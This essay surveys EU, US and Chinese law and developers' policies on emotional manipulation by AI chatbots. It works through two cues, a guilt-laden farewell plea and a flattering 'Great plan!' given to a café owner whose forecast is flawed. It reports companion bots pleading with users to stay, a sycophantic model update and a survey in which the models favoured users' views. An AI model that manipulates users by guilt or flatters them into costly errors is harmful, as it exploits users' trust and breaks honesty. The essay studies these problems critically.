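Few laws forbid an emotional cue just because it is manipulative. Most apply only if the cue also changes a decision or causes harm, and many protect only children or cover only certain products. Some developers' published rules are stricter, especially on flattery, but the companies can change them.

Two cues show where the rules apply. One is "Please don't leave, I need you!", a farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested. The other is "Great plan!", a chatbot's cheerful reply to the café owner whose forecast leaves out ingredients.

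### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. A practice is illegal under it only if it meets all four of these conditions:

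1. Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Distortion of behaviour: the technique has the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" what people do.
3. Impaired decision: it appreciably weakens their ability to make an informed decision, so they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. Significant harm: this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

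Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that its model learned by accident to plead with users.

The article also covers manipulation that people notice. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as aimed at AI that influences people without their noticing, but the act's introductory notes also mention people who notice a technique and still can't resist it. That could include a user who recognizes the companion's plea as manipulation but stays because they feel guilty.

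Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban depends on distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not on the use of a manipulative technique. It could cover an AI companion that exploits a child's trust. Loneliness and grief fit less easily, because the act's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

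The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains both bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines are not binding, that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, and that each case needs its own assessment. According to the guidelines, lawful persuasion differs from manipulation mainly in that it is open and respects people's autonomy. Appealing to someone's feelings can be lawful if the person can see what is happening and judge the appeal for themselves.

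In the guidelines' chatbot examples, whether a technique is banned depends largely on how much harm it causes. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not banned, because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. A companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it could be banned if the dependence leads to harm as serious as suicidal behaviour.

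The act's requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday emotional design. The plea "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people in the chat for an average of 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell, which is almost certainly not significant harm. Months of such pleas might cause significant harm to someone who is losing sleep. The European consumer organisation BEUC calls the act's safeguards "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). A defender of the act could reply that a ban with such large fines should be narrow, and that consumer law can deal with smaller harms.

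### Platform and consumer law

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not the design harms them. The ban applies only to services that publish their users' material, such as social networks and marketplaces. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

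A service that offers private chats with an assistant isn't clearly a platform. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* describes such chatbots as in a regulatory grey area. The campaign group CCDH (2026) wants the EU to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots and to designate the largest ones as very large search engines. That designation would make companies assess the risks of their chatbots, but Article 25 still wouldn't apply, because a search engine is not a platform.

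Consumer law covers more companies. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU. It bans misleading and aggressive practices if they are likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. It also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, which includes one kind of guilt appeal: telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. The companion makes a similar plea, but for the user's time rather than money.

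### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a *Digital Fairness Act*, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal's explanatory text notes that the directive predates the "data and attention economy". The proposal is not yet law, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

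Article 10 would ban any online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would cover every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

Two smaller changes could matter more for AI companions. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal explicitly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. That would remove the objection that the rules don't cover a farewell appeal because it takes only the user's time. The proposal also recognises vulnerability caused by "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a person's judgement. The widower who writes to an assistant every evening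 would have a better claim to protection under that wording than under the current directive, which refers to infirmity, age and credulity.

The proposal would also add ten dark patterns to the blacklist, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists them. They include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice (confirm-shaming), constantly pressing people to change a decision, and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted them. A companion's "I missed you" notification might fall under the last of these, depending on whether a fictional character counts as "someone". The Commission could add further patterns without new legislation.

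Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that adults would also be able to switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports that the leaked draft included streaks and AI functions that simulate a relationship to prolong use among these features.

An off switch helps only the people who use it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal leaves too much for users to do. Her organisation, the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), had asked that features encouraging people to spend time or money be off by default. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) also proposed presuming a design unfair if it uses emotional profiling or removes the cues that prompt people to stop.

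The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the whole category of addictive design. In its statement (ITIF, 2026), Patrick Grady argues that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The objection to the word "addictive" is reasonable, given how much researchers disagree about addiction to chatbots. It is weaker against the ban on manipulation, because a plea can exploit someone's guilt without making them addicted.

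Eastmoney reports that Germany, by contrast, objects because its government doubts the need for a regulation and would rather amend the existing directives. The Commission estimates that consumers would gain €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time, and that businesses would face continuing costs of €678 million. These figures cover everything from subscriptions to video games, so they don't show what the rules on chatbots would achieve.

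### Europe's proposal for children

The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026, directly addresses AI companions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can access to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

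This would let regulators consider a whole relationship instead of one reply. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. Each message may be harmless, but months of them could make the child rely on the companion instead of other people. Providers would have to predict this before release, although the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old very differently.

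The proposal would also stop chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. A companion without memory may seem less like a friend, but Roeingh points out that it could also miss that a child mentioned suicide the night before, which is why the exception matters. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, even though training can make a model agreeable and apparently caring without anyone designing a relationship feature.

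### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. The FTC has used its powers against dark patterns that cost people money. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case about how it signed people up for Prime and made cancelling difficult.

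In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai's developer, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Such an inquiry can inform later enforcement, but it isn't an accusation of breaking the law.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet "a user's social needs". The law requires a procedure for handling conversations about suicide, a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and a break reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging engagement, but legislators removed those provisions before the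 bill passed.

New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, defines companions more narrowly, as systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for suicidal users and remind people that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Someone who chats for a few minutes a day would never see the three-hour reminder. Allan Brooks might have seen many during his 300 hours with ChatGPT, but he already knew that it was software.

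Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. Its examples include excessive praise meant to deepen attachment, and simulated loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor tries to leave, which closely matches a farewell appeal.

It is an open question whether laws should single out companion apps. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that there is no meaningful legal distinction between companions and other chatbots, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design. Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had indeed dated general-purpose assistants. Senator Jon Husted's federal bill, the CHAT Act, would regulate companions, mainly to protect minors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act*.

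### China's rules on human-like AI

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like interactive AI services in December 2025. The draft covered products that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users of any age. It barred providers from designing these products to replace people's social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also prohibited emotional manipulation and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

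The most specific provision required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to leave, and to stop the service promptly when a user asked to, whether with a button or in words. It would be enough to show that the user said goodbye and the service didn't stop promptly, without proving that a farewell appeal was manipulative or harmful. But the rule could also prevent a useful last-minute warning.

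### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution does the same for Claude. Both documents reject flattery. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should not always agree with users or change its factual answers to suit a question's wording. The rules also prohibit it from steering users towards an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. A section OpenAI added in October 2025 discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

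Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lets Claude appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It forbids white lies and treats as a warning sign any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because the interaction is good for them. Businesses that build products on Claude can change its persona, but they may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests.

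These documents mostly govern what the model writes, not the product around it, so a model could follow every rule on flattery inside an app that sends guilt-inducing notifications and resets users' streaks at midnight. Neither document covers companion apps that run on other companies' models.

### Do companies follow the rules?

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

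The problem seems widespread, since every model in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey favoured the user's leaning. Some leanings are sensible and deserve more support, so this doesn't prove that each model broke its developer's rules. But it would be surprising if that alone explained the result for every model.

De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells is more direct evidence, but it was done before the New York and California laws took effect, so it can't show whether those laws changed anything.

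From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not how often their chatbots flatter users or plead with them to stay. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, but the fine was for breaching privacy law, so it does little to settle whether the app's emotional cues were lawful.

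### Testing the two cues

The table applies the main rules to a guilt-laden farewell and a cheerful but wrong reply. The entries are interpretations of the rules, not court decisions.

| Rule | Status | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | "Great plan!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Only if significant harm is likely | Unlikely, unless part of a manipulative technique |
| DSA, Article 25 | In force | Probably not in a standalone chatbot | Probably not |
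| EU consumer law | In force | Arguable | Probably not for a business plan |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Probably | Probably not for a business plan |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Yes, for minors, if dependence is likely | No |
| FTC powers | In force | Possible, but injury is hard to show | Possible if the company advertised reliable advice |
| California and New York companion laws | In force | Not directly | No |
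| Washington HB 2225 | Start date January 2027 | Yes, for minors | Only as excessive praise to a minor |
| China's draft rules | Published December 2025 | Yes, if it delays leaving | Unclear |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | Company policy | Forbidden | Forbidden |

EU consumer law offers the café owner little help because it protects people acting outside their trade or profession, and someone planning a café is probably acting as a business. Someone given the same mistaken forecast for a household budget would count as a consumer. Even then, rules on unfair practices mainly cover how a company sells its product, and the bad forecast is a fault in the product itself.

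The FTC has a similar limitation. It acted against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service was as good as a human lawyer. A developer that promised expert financial forecasts could face the same kind of case, but the FTC would be punishing the promise, not the friendly tone of one reply.

The laws and proposals therefore cover the farewell much better than the wrong answer. This is understandable, because a plea to stay plainly serves the company, while "Great plan!" looks like an honest mistake. But the wrong answer could cost the owner their savings, whereas the farewell delays most people by less than a minute. For now, the most direct rules against agreeing with a user's mistake are developers' own.

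### Should the law regulate tone?

The best argument for regulating tone is that users and markets do a poor job of policing it. Users rarely recognise flattery as manipulation, and companies that want people to return have a reason to keep flattering them. Children are even less able to protect themselves. Laws would also set limits that developers can't quietly rewrite, as they can with their own rules.

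There are also good arguments against legally restricting warm wording. The same sentence can comfort one person and exploit another, so a rule against it would also restrict replies to people in grief. Requiring a neutral tone could also leave much of the harm in place, because companies might comply by making their chatbots colder but just as agreeable.

In the United States, a law regulating a chatbot's tone could also conflict with constitutional free speech protections. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.ai's developer, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That decision doesn't settle the question for other courts.

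A law can avoid many of these problems by regulating specific conduct instead of warmth. It could prohibit a chatbot from claiming to need the user, or from obstructing someone who has said goodbye. An inspector could check this by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit. To test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers to agree with users, an inspector could ask the same factual questions with and without a user's opinion attached and compare the error rates. A developer could then choose any tone, as long as the chatbot gives a café owner who hopes to break even in month three the same forecast as one who offers no opinion.
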